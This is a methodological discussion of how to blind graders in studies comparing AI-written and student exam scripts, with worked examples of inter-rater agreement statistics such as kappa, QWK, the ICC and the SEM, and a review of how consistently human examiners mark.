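Knowing who graded a script can also affect a mark, which is easy to confuse with the effect of knowing who wrote it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, since some teachers saw an exercise with four of its five answers correct, which deserved 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. A checklist showed which answers were correct.

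When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 if they believed an algorithm had. This difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the error under the human label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the average errors were 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

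The teachers were therefore more willing to let a harsh mark stand if they thought a machine had given it. This is evidence about trust in AI graders, not about how the same teachers would mark an essay by an AI. They could easily trust a machine's harsh marks and still mark down its writing.

For an AI study, the size of the errors under both labels is more worrying than the difference between them. The correct mark under the checklist was 2 out of 10, so a teacher who kept the proposed 5 would have been off by 3 points. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored on the proposed mark, meaning that they stayed too close to it. But every teacher saw a proposed mark, so we can't tell how much of the error it caused, and some teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone a mark as low as 2.

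The result is still a good reason to give a second grader an unmarked copy. If the second grader can see the first mark, the two marks will probably be closer than independent marks would be, and the grading will look more reliable than it is.

### The hypothesis and the study itself

Graders who know that a study compares AI with students may guess what result the researchers want. Researchers can keep the purpose from them even if they can't hide which scripts are the AI's. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* recommends the same for diet trials, where participants can often tell which diet they are on. Hiding the aim of the trial may still limit the effect of their expectations. In an exam study, the invitation could describe the task as a check on marking standards, which would be true but incomplete. An ethics committee would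 have to approve the wording, and the researchers should explain the real purpose afterwards.

Graders who don't know about the study have no reason to mark more carefully than usual, but they may still suspect AI. Scarfe and colleagues report that Reading's graders talked about AI daily in the summer of 2023. Some put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with scripts they found suspicious, and some ran those scripts through online AI detectors. Blinding can't prevent these checks, but graders may also suspect AI in an ordinary exam, so the marks reflect what an AI answer would earn in practice.

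### What gives an AI script away

Layout is the easiest sign of AI authorship to remove, and Ding and colleagues removed their models' headings and bullet points. At Reading, the short answers went into an online form and only the essays were separate documents, so only the essays needed varied heading styles. All four AI scripts that graders flagged were short-answer scripts, which suggests that graders did not identify them by document layout.

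Length is harder to disguise when a model misses the word limit, as GPT-4 did. Graders who see a dozen essays that all stop near 1,100 words may suspect they share a source, even though any one of them could pass for the work of a student who ran out of time.

The Reading graders had guidance on spotting misconduct, which listed signs that also describe much AI writing: answers too good for a timed exam, material from outside the course and citations that did not support the claims. An invented reference is stronger evidence than any feature of style because a grader can check whether the reference exists. However, Reading's exams did not require a reference list, so a grader might have had only a surname and a year to search for.

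Apparent signs of human authorship can mislead graders too. Chen and colleagues cite research in which readers took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as evidence that a person had written a text, although these were unreliable signs.

At ETH, one grader had been suspicious while marking. The others said they could not tell the AI's solutions from the students', even after learning which were the AI's. Students' proofs vary widely in structure and notation, so a slightly unusual one doesn't stand out. The graders found the AI's errors tiring, because a confidently written but wrong argument took longer to disprove than a correct one took to check. That extra effort could affect a mark even if the grader never thinks of AI.

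### How to test whether the blind held

Researchers can ask graders who they think wrote each script and how sure they are. The grading rubric in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) has a five-step scale for this, from confidence that a text is completely human-written to a belief that AI wrote all of it, with AI-assisted human writing in the middle. But a question on the mark sheet prompts graders to think about authorship while they are still marking, so it is safer to ask once all the marks are in, even if graders then need to look at the scripts again.

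A raw percentage of correct guesses can be misleading. Suppose that 5 of 100 scripts are by an AI and a grader guesses "student" every time. The grader is right about 95% of the scripts without having detected anything. Bang's blinding index, which comes from medical trials, avoids this by treating each group separately:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

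An index of 1 means every guess was correct, −1 means every guess was wrong, and 0 means there were as many correct guesses as wrong ones. A grader who always guesses "student" scores +1 on the student scripts and −1 on the AI scripts, for an average of 0. When nobody answers "don't know", this average equals the share of AI scripts that graders call AI minus the share of student scripts they call AI.

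*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 278 women in two trials of a fertility procedure guessed whether they had had the real procedure or a sham version. Half had each. Of the 139 who had the real one, 89 guessed correctly, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 did not know, giving an index of (89 − 18) / 139 = 0.51. The index in the sham group was 0.23. Both groups guessed better than chance, largely because the real procedure hurt more.

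People who answer "don't know" may still have a suspicion. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial with 13 patients in each group, in which researchers pressed patients who had answered "don't know" to guess. The index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. In groups this small, a single changed answer moves the index by at least 0.08, so the shifts may be largely due to chance. A study with four or five AI scripts has the same problem and can't establish that its blinding worked.

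If graders rate their suspicion on a scale, researchers can use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI script gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, whatever the share of AI scripts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), reports an AUC of 0.70 for five admissions officers at a US master's program in public policy, who each judged up to 100 application essays, half of them probably AI-written. The researchers relied on a commercial AI detector because they did not know for certain who had written the essays, so the figure measures how well the officers agreed with the detector.

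Scarfe and colleagues measured detection by counting misconduct flags, which are a poor substitute for graders' guesses about which essays were AI-written. A grader who thinks an essay is probably AI-written may still decide not to accuse the student. The low flag rate at Reading shows that a cheating student would probably have escaped trouble, but graders may still have had suspicions that could have affected their marks.

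### Correct guesses and lower marks

Once researchers have the guesses, they can check whether suspected scripts got different marks. Isley and colleagues found that the admissions officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought were AI-written. The researchers adjusted for the officer, an automated quality score, the applicant's background and the detector's verdict on who wrote the essay. Each step up the six-point suspicion scale then went with a 0.11-point drop on the six-point quality scale, or just over half a point from one end to the other. The detector's verdict made no detectable difference to the ratings.

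This result is consistent with officers penalizing suspected AI use, which the program's rules prohibited. But it could also arise if officers disliked an essay first and then attributed its faults to AI. Adjusting for the automated score controls for quality only imperfectly, since the score's correlation with the officers' ratings was 0.70. An officer may notice an empty paragraph that the score doesn't reflect, and conclude both that the essay is weak and that AI wrote it.

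Several studies show that people judge authorship partly by quality. In *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), students gave human and AI lecture slides the same median rating and could not reliably tell them apart, but tended to attribute the slides they thought were worse to AI. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, and this was equally true of AI-made favourites. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, even though the AI's poems had higher ratings overall.

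The fertility trials are a particularly clear example because the procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who guessed at the end, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant. Their guesses could not have caused the pregnancies, so some women had evidently used the outcome to guess the treatment.

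Exam graders may associate AI with good work, as some did at the University of Reading when an answer seemed too good to be true. Suppose that an AI writes 50 scripts worth 70 marks and 50 worth 60, and that the graders mark them all fairly. They suspect AI in 40 of the better scripts and 20 of the weaker ones. The scripts they suspect will average 66.7 marks and the rest 62.5, so it will look as if suspecting AI led them to give about four extra marks.

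Comparing graders who disagreed about who wrote the same script is an improvement, since both graded work of the same quality. But one grader may have suspected AI because they liked the script less. Assigning human or AI labels at random solves this problem because chance determines what each grader believes about the author. Researchers could give copies of some scripts with these labels to a separate group of graders and leave the main group blind.

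Medical researchers disagree about whether these guesses are worth reporting. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, no longer asks for them. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* attributes this to the difficulty of telling whether patients guessed correctly because the treatment worked, or did better because they had guessed. The article objects that dropping the guesses makes it harder to learn how expectations affect results. The objection seems right for exam studies. Guesses are easy to collect, and if they are no better than chance in a large enough sample, graders' beliefs are unlikely to explain a gap between AI and student marks. If they are better than chance, researchers need a label experiment.

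### Whether to edit AI answers

Editing AI answers helps hide their origin from graders, but it also changes the text being graded. Ding and colleagues argue that their edits left the reasoning intact. Scarfe and colleagues made almost no edits because they wanted a baseline for what marks pure AI text gets and how often graders detect it. They point out that a student who cheats would probably edit the answers and be harder to catch.

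In a study of answer quality, whether researchers should edit AI answers to hide their origin depends on what the edit changes. Switching the font is harmless, but turning bullet points into paragraphs may affect the grade if the rubric rewards clear presentation or if the bullets hid the lack of a connected argument. Researchers should leave invented references in, even though they can reveal that an AI wrote the answer, because a student who made up a source would lose marks for it too.

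Researchers can avoid some edits by asking the model for plain paragraphs without headings, so that the text stays as the model wrote it. They can also convert every script, including the students', to one plain format under written rules. Removing the students' headings too is fairer to the AI but makes the exam slightly less realistic.

Researchers can also measure the effect of editing by giving the original and edited versions of the same answers to different graders. If the graders are blind, a difference in marks could come from the edit or from graders recognising the originals as AI work. Telling both groups that an AI wrote the answers rules out recognition, so any difference beyond what chance and grader severity explain is the effect of the edit.

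## Statistics for agreement between graders

To judge how much of a gap in marks could come from the graders, researchers have two or more of them mark the same scripts independently and then measure how far the marks agree. There are about a dozen statistics for this, and the choice matters because the same marks can score anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose graders A and B mark five scripts:

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Script 5 | Average |
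|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 58 | 62 | 65 | 68 | 72 | 65 |
| Grader B | 64 | 68 | 71 | 74 | 78 | 71 |

If grader B gives every script six marks more than grader A, the two put the scripts in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but never give the same mark. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is how well a measurement tells apart the things it measures, from agreement, which is how close to identical the scores are. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, which causes trouble because graders can be reliable without agreeing, as A and B are.

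### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of scripts that get the same mark from both graders, which is 0% for A and B. Adjacent agreement is the share of scripts whose two marks differ by no more than a set amount. Corsi and colleagues set this at three marks, which again gives A and B 0%, but a limit of six would give them 100%. They also count the scripts that both graders place in the same degree class. A and B agree on the class of two scripts out of five, since both give script 2 an upper second and script 5 a first.

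These percentages are easy to understand but hard to compare between studies. Graders agree more often on a three-level rubric than on a scale of 0 to 100, and more often when the marks are bunched. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' English essays, reports adjacent agreement because both human and LLM scores lay close to their averages, which can make chance-corrected statistics misleading. But bunching also inflates adjacent agreement. If two graders picked whole marks from 60 to 66 at random, they would be within three marks of each other 76% of the time.

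In *Quantifying marker agreement*, Tom Bramley recommends a simple alternative, the average and standard deviation of the differences between two graders' marks. The average measures relative severity, and the standard deviation measures their remaining disagreement. For A and B, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 0. In Bramley's example, a marker averages 0.8 marks below the senior examiner on a 15-mark question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.39. About 95% of the marker's marks should then fall between six below the examiner's and four above. Plotting each difference against the senior examiner's mark can also show central tendency.

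### Correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line:

r = covariance of the two graders' marks / (standard deviation of A's marks × standard deviation of B's marks)

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of marks, so it measures only how closely the graders agree on the order of the scripts. Both correlations are exactly 1 for graders A and B.

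Adding six to all of B's marks changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations, so correlation does not measure severity. The correlation would still be 1 if B gave everyone 40 marks less and failed the entire class. Graders can also disagree about individual scripts even when the correlation is high. In Bramley's example of marks for a 20-mark essay, the correlation is 0.90, but several marks differ from the senior examiner's by at least three. A high correlation alone shows only that the graders rank scripts similarly, which is not enough if the study depends on a pass mark or a class boundary.

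### Cohen's kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

Two graders who award only a few different grades will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same proportions of grades but assigned them at random. Grader A puts 20% of the scripts in the lower second class, 60% in the upper second and 20% in the First. Grader B puts 40% in the upper second and 60% in the First. They would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36% of the scripts. They actually agree on 40%, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.06.

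That is a harsh figure for two graders who are never more than one class apart. Cohen's kappa treats an upper second against a First as seriously as a Fail against a First. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by its squared size instead. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

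QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

If the classes are numbered from 0 for a Fail to 4 for a First, the average squared difference between the grades is 0.6, compared with 1.0 expected by chance, so QWK is 0.40. Linear weights, which penalise disagreements in proportion to their size, would give 0.21. The same five scripts can therefore give 0.06, 0.21 or 0.40, depending on the weights. Van Oest (2022), in *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter*, advises researchers to choose the weights before they collect data.

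Researchers can also calculate QWK from the marks themselves. The average squared difference between A and B is 36, compared with an expected 82.4, so QWK is 0.56. The difference in severity lowers this figure, as it should. Corsi and colleagues also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by the highest value that the two graders' distributions of marks allow. A and B reach that maximum, so their normalised QWK is 1, which again does not reflect their difference in severity.

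According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the most common statistic in research on LLM essay scoring. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that its squared penalty is fixed and need not match what a disagreement means for a student. This matters for exams because marks of 68 and 72 receive the same penalty as marks of 62 and 66, although only the first pair crosses a degree-class boundary.

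QWK and Cohen's kappa also depend on how the marks are distributed. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, compares two cases in which a pair of raters agree on 180 of 200 yes-or-no decisions. Kappa is 0.80 when the raters use both answers equally often, but 0.44 when about 90% of the answers are the same. On an exam that about 90% of students pass, graders would agree on about 82% of the scripts by chance, so agreeing on 90% is only slightly better than chance.

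In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) prefer variants of Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Its unweighted version would give 0.80 and 0.88 in those two cases, which looks more sensible, but it can also be high when one grader ignores the scripts. If A passes 90% of the scripts and B passes all of them without reading any, kappa is 0 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.89. For pass–fail decisions, printing the four counts (both pass, both fail, and each kind of disagreement) is safer than relying on either coefficient.

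Bramley's more basic objection to kappa is that an exam board already expects its markers to agree more often than chance would produce, and wants to know how far they fall short of perfect agreement.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between scripts. It has a consistency form, which ignores severity, and an absolute-agreement form, which counts it as error:

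ICC(C,1) = quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

ICC(A,1) = quality variance / (quality variance + severity variance + error variance)

The labels ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1) come from *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996). C stands for consistency, A for absolute agreement and 1 for a single grader's mark. The same statistics appear in older work as ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1), respectively.

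Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show how to estimate the variances when *k* graders each mark all *n* scripts. The method starts from three "mean squares", which for A and B are:

- Between scripts (MSS): the variance of the scripts' average marks, multiplied by *k*. The averages are 61, 65, 68, 71 and 75, with a variance of 29, so MSS = 58.
- Between graders (MSG): the variance of the graders' averages, multiplied by *n*. The averages are 65 and 71, with a variance of 18, so MSG = 90.
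- Error (MSE): the variance left after allowing for scripts and graders. Nothing is left, so MSE = 0.

Then:

quality variance = (MSS − MSE) / *k* = 58 / 2 = 29

severity variance = (MSG − MSE) / *n* = 90 / 5 = 18

error variance = MSE = 0

The consistency ICC is 29 / 29 = 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 29 / 47 = 0.62. The whole difference is due to B's six extra marks.

The gap can be much larger. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, worked through an example in which four judges rated the same six targets. The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* gives the judges' average ratings, which ranged from 2.50 for the strictest to 7.67 for the most lenient. The ICC was 0.71 for consistency and 0.29 for absolute agreement. Across all the forms Shrout and Fleiss describe, including those for the average of all four judges, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Readers need to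 know which form was used to interpret an ICC, but Shrout and Fleiss complained that researchers often failed to report it.

John Bartko argued that the consistency form was never appropriate for raters, because raters who differ in severity are not interchangeable. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed. One of their examples has the same design as many AI studies, in which each judge rates some targets from each of several groups. If the researchers pool all the judges' marks and compare the groups' averages, differences in severity add to the error, so they need the absolute-agreement form. If they compare the groups separately for each judge and then average the differences, each judge's severity cancels out, so the consistency form is right.

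A study can tolerate large differences in severity between graders if every grader marks both AI and student scripts and the researchers compare the two within each grader. Those differences would still be a problem for the claim that the AI passed, because passing depends on how high the marks are.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms when graders differ in severity. They also describe a test for such differences, the ratio F = MSG / MSE, which should be near 1 if there are none. Its expected value is 1 + *n* × (severity variance / error variance), where *n* is the number of scripts. If the standard deviation is 1 mark for severity and 5 marks for error, the expected ratio is 1.4 with ten scripts and 17 with 400. Researchers could easily miss the difference in a small study and overestimate its importance in a large one. The size of the severity gap in marks is more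 informative than the test.

### More than two graders, and missing marks

Kappa and QWK handle two graders. For three or more, Doewes and colleagues suggest calculating kappa for every pair and averaging the results, or using a statistic designed for larger groups, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For percentage marks, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between marks for the same script, and expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two marks in the data. Alpha for A and B is 1 − 36 / 71.6 = 0.50, so it counts severity as disagreement. Alpha can be calculated when some marks are missing, and it works with categories, ordered levels or numbers. Bramley doubts that any single statistic can do all this, and points out that alpha, like kappa, depends on the distribution of marks.

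In many studies each script goes to a different pair of graders. The one-way ICC suits that design if graders are assigned at random, but it can't separate grader severity from other error. To separate them, researchers need graders to mark some scripts in common, and they need a statistical model.

| Who marks what | Classes or rubric levels | Percentage marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders mark every script | Exact agreement and QWK | Average and standard deviation of differences, both ICCs |
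| Several graders mark every script | Average of pairwise QWKs, or Krippendorff's alpha | Both ICCs |
| Each script goes to some of the graders | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha or one-way ICC |

No statistic can help if each script has only one independent mark, as most did at Reading.

### Why AI scripts give low coefficients

Reliability coefficients measure how much the scripts differ in quality relative to the graders' errors, so they fall when the scripts are alike. Suppose the graders are equally severe and their random errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks on every script. If the quality of the students' scripts has a standard deviation of 8, the ICC is 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.80. If the AI's scripts are more alike, with a standard deviation of 2, the ICC is only 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.20, even though the graders' errors are the same size.

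Low reliability with high agreement will be common in AI studies, because a model that answers the same question repeatedly tends to produce similar answers. If all the scripts were equally good, the ICC would be 0 even if the graders were never more than a mark apart. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating journals' policies, mentions that this combination is possible but rare, though it may be the usual pattern among AI scripts.

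QWK behaves the same way. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater scores three items 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the last item a 4 instead, QWK rises to almost 0.8, although the size of their disagreements is unchanged.

Pooling AI and student scripts can instead make the ICC misleadingly high. Suppose two groups of equal size both have the AI scripts' narrow spread and an ICC of 0.20, but their average quality differs by 20 marks. The gap between the groups counts as quality variance, so the ICC for the pooled scripts is 104 / (104 + 16) = 0.87. The graders can tell the groups apart but are still poor at ranking the scripts within either group. Researchers should therefore calculate the coefficients for AI and student scripts separately.

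### The standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement (SEM) avoids most of this problem because it expresses the graders' error in marks:

SEM = standard deviation of the marks × √(1 − reliability)

In the example above, the students' marks have a standard deviation of 8.9 and a reliability of 0.80, and the AI's marks have a standard deviation of 4.5 and a reliability of 0.20. The SEM is 4 marks for both. About 95% of the marks that graders might give a script should fall within two SEMs of its true mark. A script with a true mark of 66 could therefore get anything from 58, a lower second, to 74, a first.

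The SEM depends on whether the ICC used to calculate it measures consistency or absolute agreement. For graders A and B, the SEM is 0 with the consistency ICC and 4.2 marks with the absolute-agreement ICC.

An error of 4 marks matters a lot to a student but less to an AI study that compares averages, because random errors partly cancel out. If the random error is typically 4 marks per script, the error in the average of 16 AI scripts is typically 4 / √16 = 1 mark. So a low ICC for AI scripts is no reason to distrust their average, provided that the SEM is small and the researchers have accounted for grader severity.

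### Averaging several graders

Researchers can reduce random error by having several people mark each script and averaging their marks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *m* graders from the reliability *R* of one:

reliability of the average = *mR* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*R*)

If one grader's reliability is 0.60, the combined reliability of two graders is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75, of three 0.82 and of four 0.86. The second grader adds 0.15, while the fourth adds only 0.04. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* cites a 1971 study by Lucas in which going from one marker to two also brought the greatest improvement.

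Shrout and Fleiss suggest using the Spearman-Brown formula to plan how many graders a study needs. Researchers run a pilot, take the lower end of the confidence interval for a single grader's reliability, and calculate how many graders they need for the average score to reach a target reliability. If the lower end is 0.45 and the target is 0.75, the formula gives 3.7, so they need four graders.

The average of several graders' marks can be reliable even when a single grader's marks are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe how Marjorie Bayes reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of 30 observers' ratings of personal warmth. The reliability for a single observer was below 0.30 (the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.23), yet she drew conclusions about single observers. An AI study that averages five graders' marks per script could make the same mistake if it claimed that an ordinary university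 marker would have given those marks.

The formula also assumes that graders' errors are independent. A shared weakness for fluent prose survives averaging and even raises their measured reliability.

### High agreement and wrong marks

Graders can agree without measuring what the exam is supposed to test. Two graders who marked essays purely by length, for example, would agree almost perfectly. Corsi and colleagues also point out that two assessors can arrive at the same mark by weighing entirely different evidence, so agreement doesn't always show that graders are responding to the same things.

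*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, by Resnick, Kong and colleagues, gives an example about classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that applies equally to graders. Suppose that a senior grader judges correctly whether a proof is valid 90% of the time, and a new grader agrees with those judgments 90% of the time. The new grader could be right about every proof, disagreeing only where the senior grader was wrong, or right about only 80% of them, repeating all the senior grader's mistakes and adding as many new ones. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so someone has to check the proofs to tell them apart.

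If both graders miss the flaw in a proof, that counts as agreement. This matters most when AI answers contain errors that are hard to spot, like the confident but wrong arguments at ETH.

### Verbal labels and what to report

Researchers often translate coefficients into words using published cut-offs. By the cut-offs of Koo and Li, which *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* quotes, an ICC is moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, good up to 0.90 and excellent above that. By Cicchetti's, which *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* uses for scans of heel fractures, it is good from 0.60 and excellent from 0.75. For kappa, many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch that starts at "slight". The five scripts can earn almost any label:

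| Statistic for graders A and B | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | Excellent |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.62 | Good (Cicchetti) or moderate (Koo and Li) |
| QWK on marks | 0.56 | Moderate |
| QWK on degree classes | 0.40 | Fair |
| Cohen's kappa on degree classes | 0.06 | Slight |

Researchers sometimes confuse these scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* attributes Cicchetti's cut-offs to Koo and Li, then calls an ICC of 0.751 "good", although it would be "excellent" under the cut-offs the paper lists.

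The labels aren't very useful for exam studies because their cut-offs are the same whatever the form of the coefficient, however widely the scripts vary, and whatever decision depends on the marks. On Cicchetti's scale, the careful graders in the earlier example would be "excellent" on student scripts and "poor" on AI scripts. An SEM of 4 marks may be small enough for comparing two averages but far too large for deciding who gets a First.

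Health researchers have had guidelines for reporting studies of reliability and agreement since 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* covers who the raters were and what population the subjects came from. Pittelkow and colleagues are preparing an update, partly because researchers still confuse reliability with agreement. In an AI exam study, the equivalent is to report how many graders marked each script, how the researchers assigned the scripts, what training the graders had and whether they could see each other's marks.

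For percentage marks, researchers should report the average difference between graders, the standard deviation of the differences, both ICCs with confidence intervals, and the SEM. For classes or rubric levels, a table showing how often each pair of grades occurred is more useful than kappa alone. Researchers should report all of these separately for AI and student scripts. With only four or five AI scripts, any coefficient will be very imprecise, so it is better to print the individual marks.

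## How closely human examiners agree

University examiners who mark the same scripts independently tend to agree roughly on which are better, but their marks can differ by a whole degree class. Corsi and colleagues cite two studies of the correlation between examiners' marks. In 1990 Laming reported correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 for university exam answers that pairs of examiners had marked blind. In 1997 Dracup reported correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in the compulsory units of UK psychology degrees. Correlations in optional units were lower and sometimes not statistically significant, but these units tend to have fewer students, which makes the estimates less precise.

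If two examiners are equally reliable, the correlation between their marks equals the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between scripts. At a correlation of 0.47, more than half the variance is error. When marks have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of measurement is 5.8 marks at a correlation of 0.47, 4.2 at 0.72 and 2.1 at 0.93. These figures don't include differences in severity between examiners, which add further error.

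Experienced examiners can still disagree widely. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a 1994 study in which Newstead and Dennis had 14 psychology examiners mark the same six undergraduate scripts. All 14 also served as external examiners, whom universities appoint to check other people's marking. In the most extreme case, one examiner gave an essay 50 and another gave it 85. If the marks were normally distributed, a 35-mark range among 14 examiners would suggest a standard deviation of about 10 marks for that essay.

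Graders of programming work agree no better, even with a shared rubric. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 people grade 40 introductory Java assignments each, in groups of four that graded the same work. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation, against a recommended minimum of 0.667. Alpha is low whenever scripts are alike, so similar assignments may partly explain this result. But graders were also inconsistent with themselves, which similarity between assignments can't explain. When one assignment was included twice, only one of the 22 graders who didn't notice gave it the same four grades again, and the grades for correctness changed by 1.79 on average.

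### Essays and structured questions

The largest comparisons between subjects come from Ofqual, which regulates England's school exams, including GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and AS and A levels, taken at 17 and 18. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners per paper mark the same 100 anonymised scripts, with each examiner marking them in a different random order. They compared every mark with the one given by the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017 to estimate the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, which is the grade that senior examiners' marks would produce.

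| Subject | Standard deviation of differences from the principal examiner, % of marks available | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.9 (GCSE) | 88% |
| Biology | 4.2 (GCSE) | 79% |
| English language | 6.6 (GCSE) | 52% |
| Economics | 7.6 (A level) | 58% |
| English literature | 11.3 (GCSE), 11.4 (AS) | 51% |
| History | 14.8 (AS) | 51% |

For psychology papers, the chance of an exact grade match averaged 64%. The chance is higher for a whole qualification, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. Across whole qualifications, it ranged from 52% for one in English language and literature to 96% for one in mathematics. The chance of being within one grade was above 95% in every qualification.

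The grade figures depend on the width of the grades as well as on the examiners, so economics does better than English language in the last column even though its examiners disagree more about marks. Rhead and colleagues assume that marks follow a normal distribution and calculate what share of them falls within the grade. By the same method, if an examiner's error has a standard deviation of 4 marks, a script worth 65 has a 79% chance of being placed in the upper second class, which is 10 marks wide. The chance falls to about 50% for a script worth exactly 60, the bottom of the class.

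The gap between subjects is partly due to the mark scheme. In mathematics it can specify which answer or line of working earns each mark, while an essay examiner has to weigh, say, an argument's originality against its thin evidence. The number of questions also matters. Holmes and colleagues found that disagreement about a question is roughly proportional to the marks it carries. If its standard deviation is 15% of those marks, it is 15 marks on a single 100-mark essay and 0.75 marks on each of twenty 5-mark questions. If the errors on the twenty questions are independent, the standard deviation for the whole paper is 0.75 × √20, or about 3.4 marks. Splitting up the paper would therefore remove most of the disagreement even if examiners were no more consistent on each question. Murphy (1978), in *Reliability of marking in eight GCE examinations*, also concluded that subject, question type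 and the number of questions all appear to affect reliability.

In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because a severe examiner is likely to be severe on every question. Holmes and colleagues estimated how much this matters by simulating exams in which a randomly chosen examiner marked each question. The standard deviation fell by 10% on average, and by 15% in English language. Most of the disagreement therefore came from particular answers rather than general severity.

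Graders don't always agree closely on long solutions, even in technical subjects. Messer and colleagues describe a study by Henderson and colleagues in which 30 instructors marked answers to an introductory exam involving calculus. Of two answers, 12 instructors gave the higher mark to the one with sound reasoning, 13 gave it to the one with the correct result, and five gave both the same mark. The ETH algorithm proofs are probably more like these answers than like GCSE mathematics.

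Even when examiners agree closely about answers, grades remain uncertain because an exam can include only a small number of questions. *A quantitative analysis of uncertainty in the grading of written exams* estimates that this uncertainty is typically three grades, based on 2,788 students' results in 23 mathematics and physics exams.

### What rubrics, meetings and monitoring change

A rubric helps only as far as graders read it the same way. In 2016, Bloxham and colleagues studied how 24 experienced assessors in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history judged student work. According to Messer and colleagues, each assessor took assignments three at a time, explained what two had in common that the third lacked, and then scored the assignments on the qualities this identified. Within each subject, the assessors' rankings of these qualities showed no consistency. This explains why marks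 differ, but it doesn't measure how much a common rubric would help, because each assessor worked from their own list.

Messer and colleagues also review research on improving consistency:

- Jönsson and Svingby, who analysed 75 studies, found that rubrics can improve reliability if they score each aspect separately, are specific to the topic and come with examples or training.
- Ahoniemi and colleagues tested a rubric tool with ready-made feedback phrases. Without it, the most lenient grader's marks differed significantly from those of two stricter graders. With it, there were no significant differences.
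- Borela and Roy reported that the variance in teaching assistants' grades fell after a workshop on using a rubric.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a difference can stop being statistically significant without disappearing.

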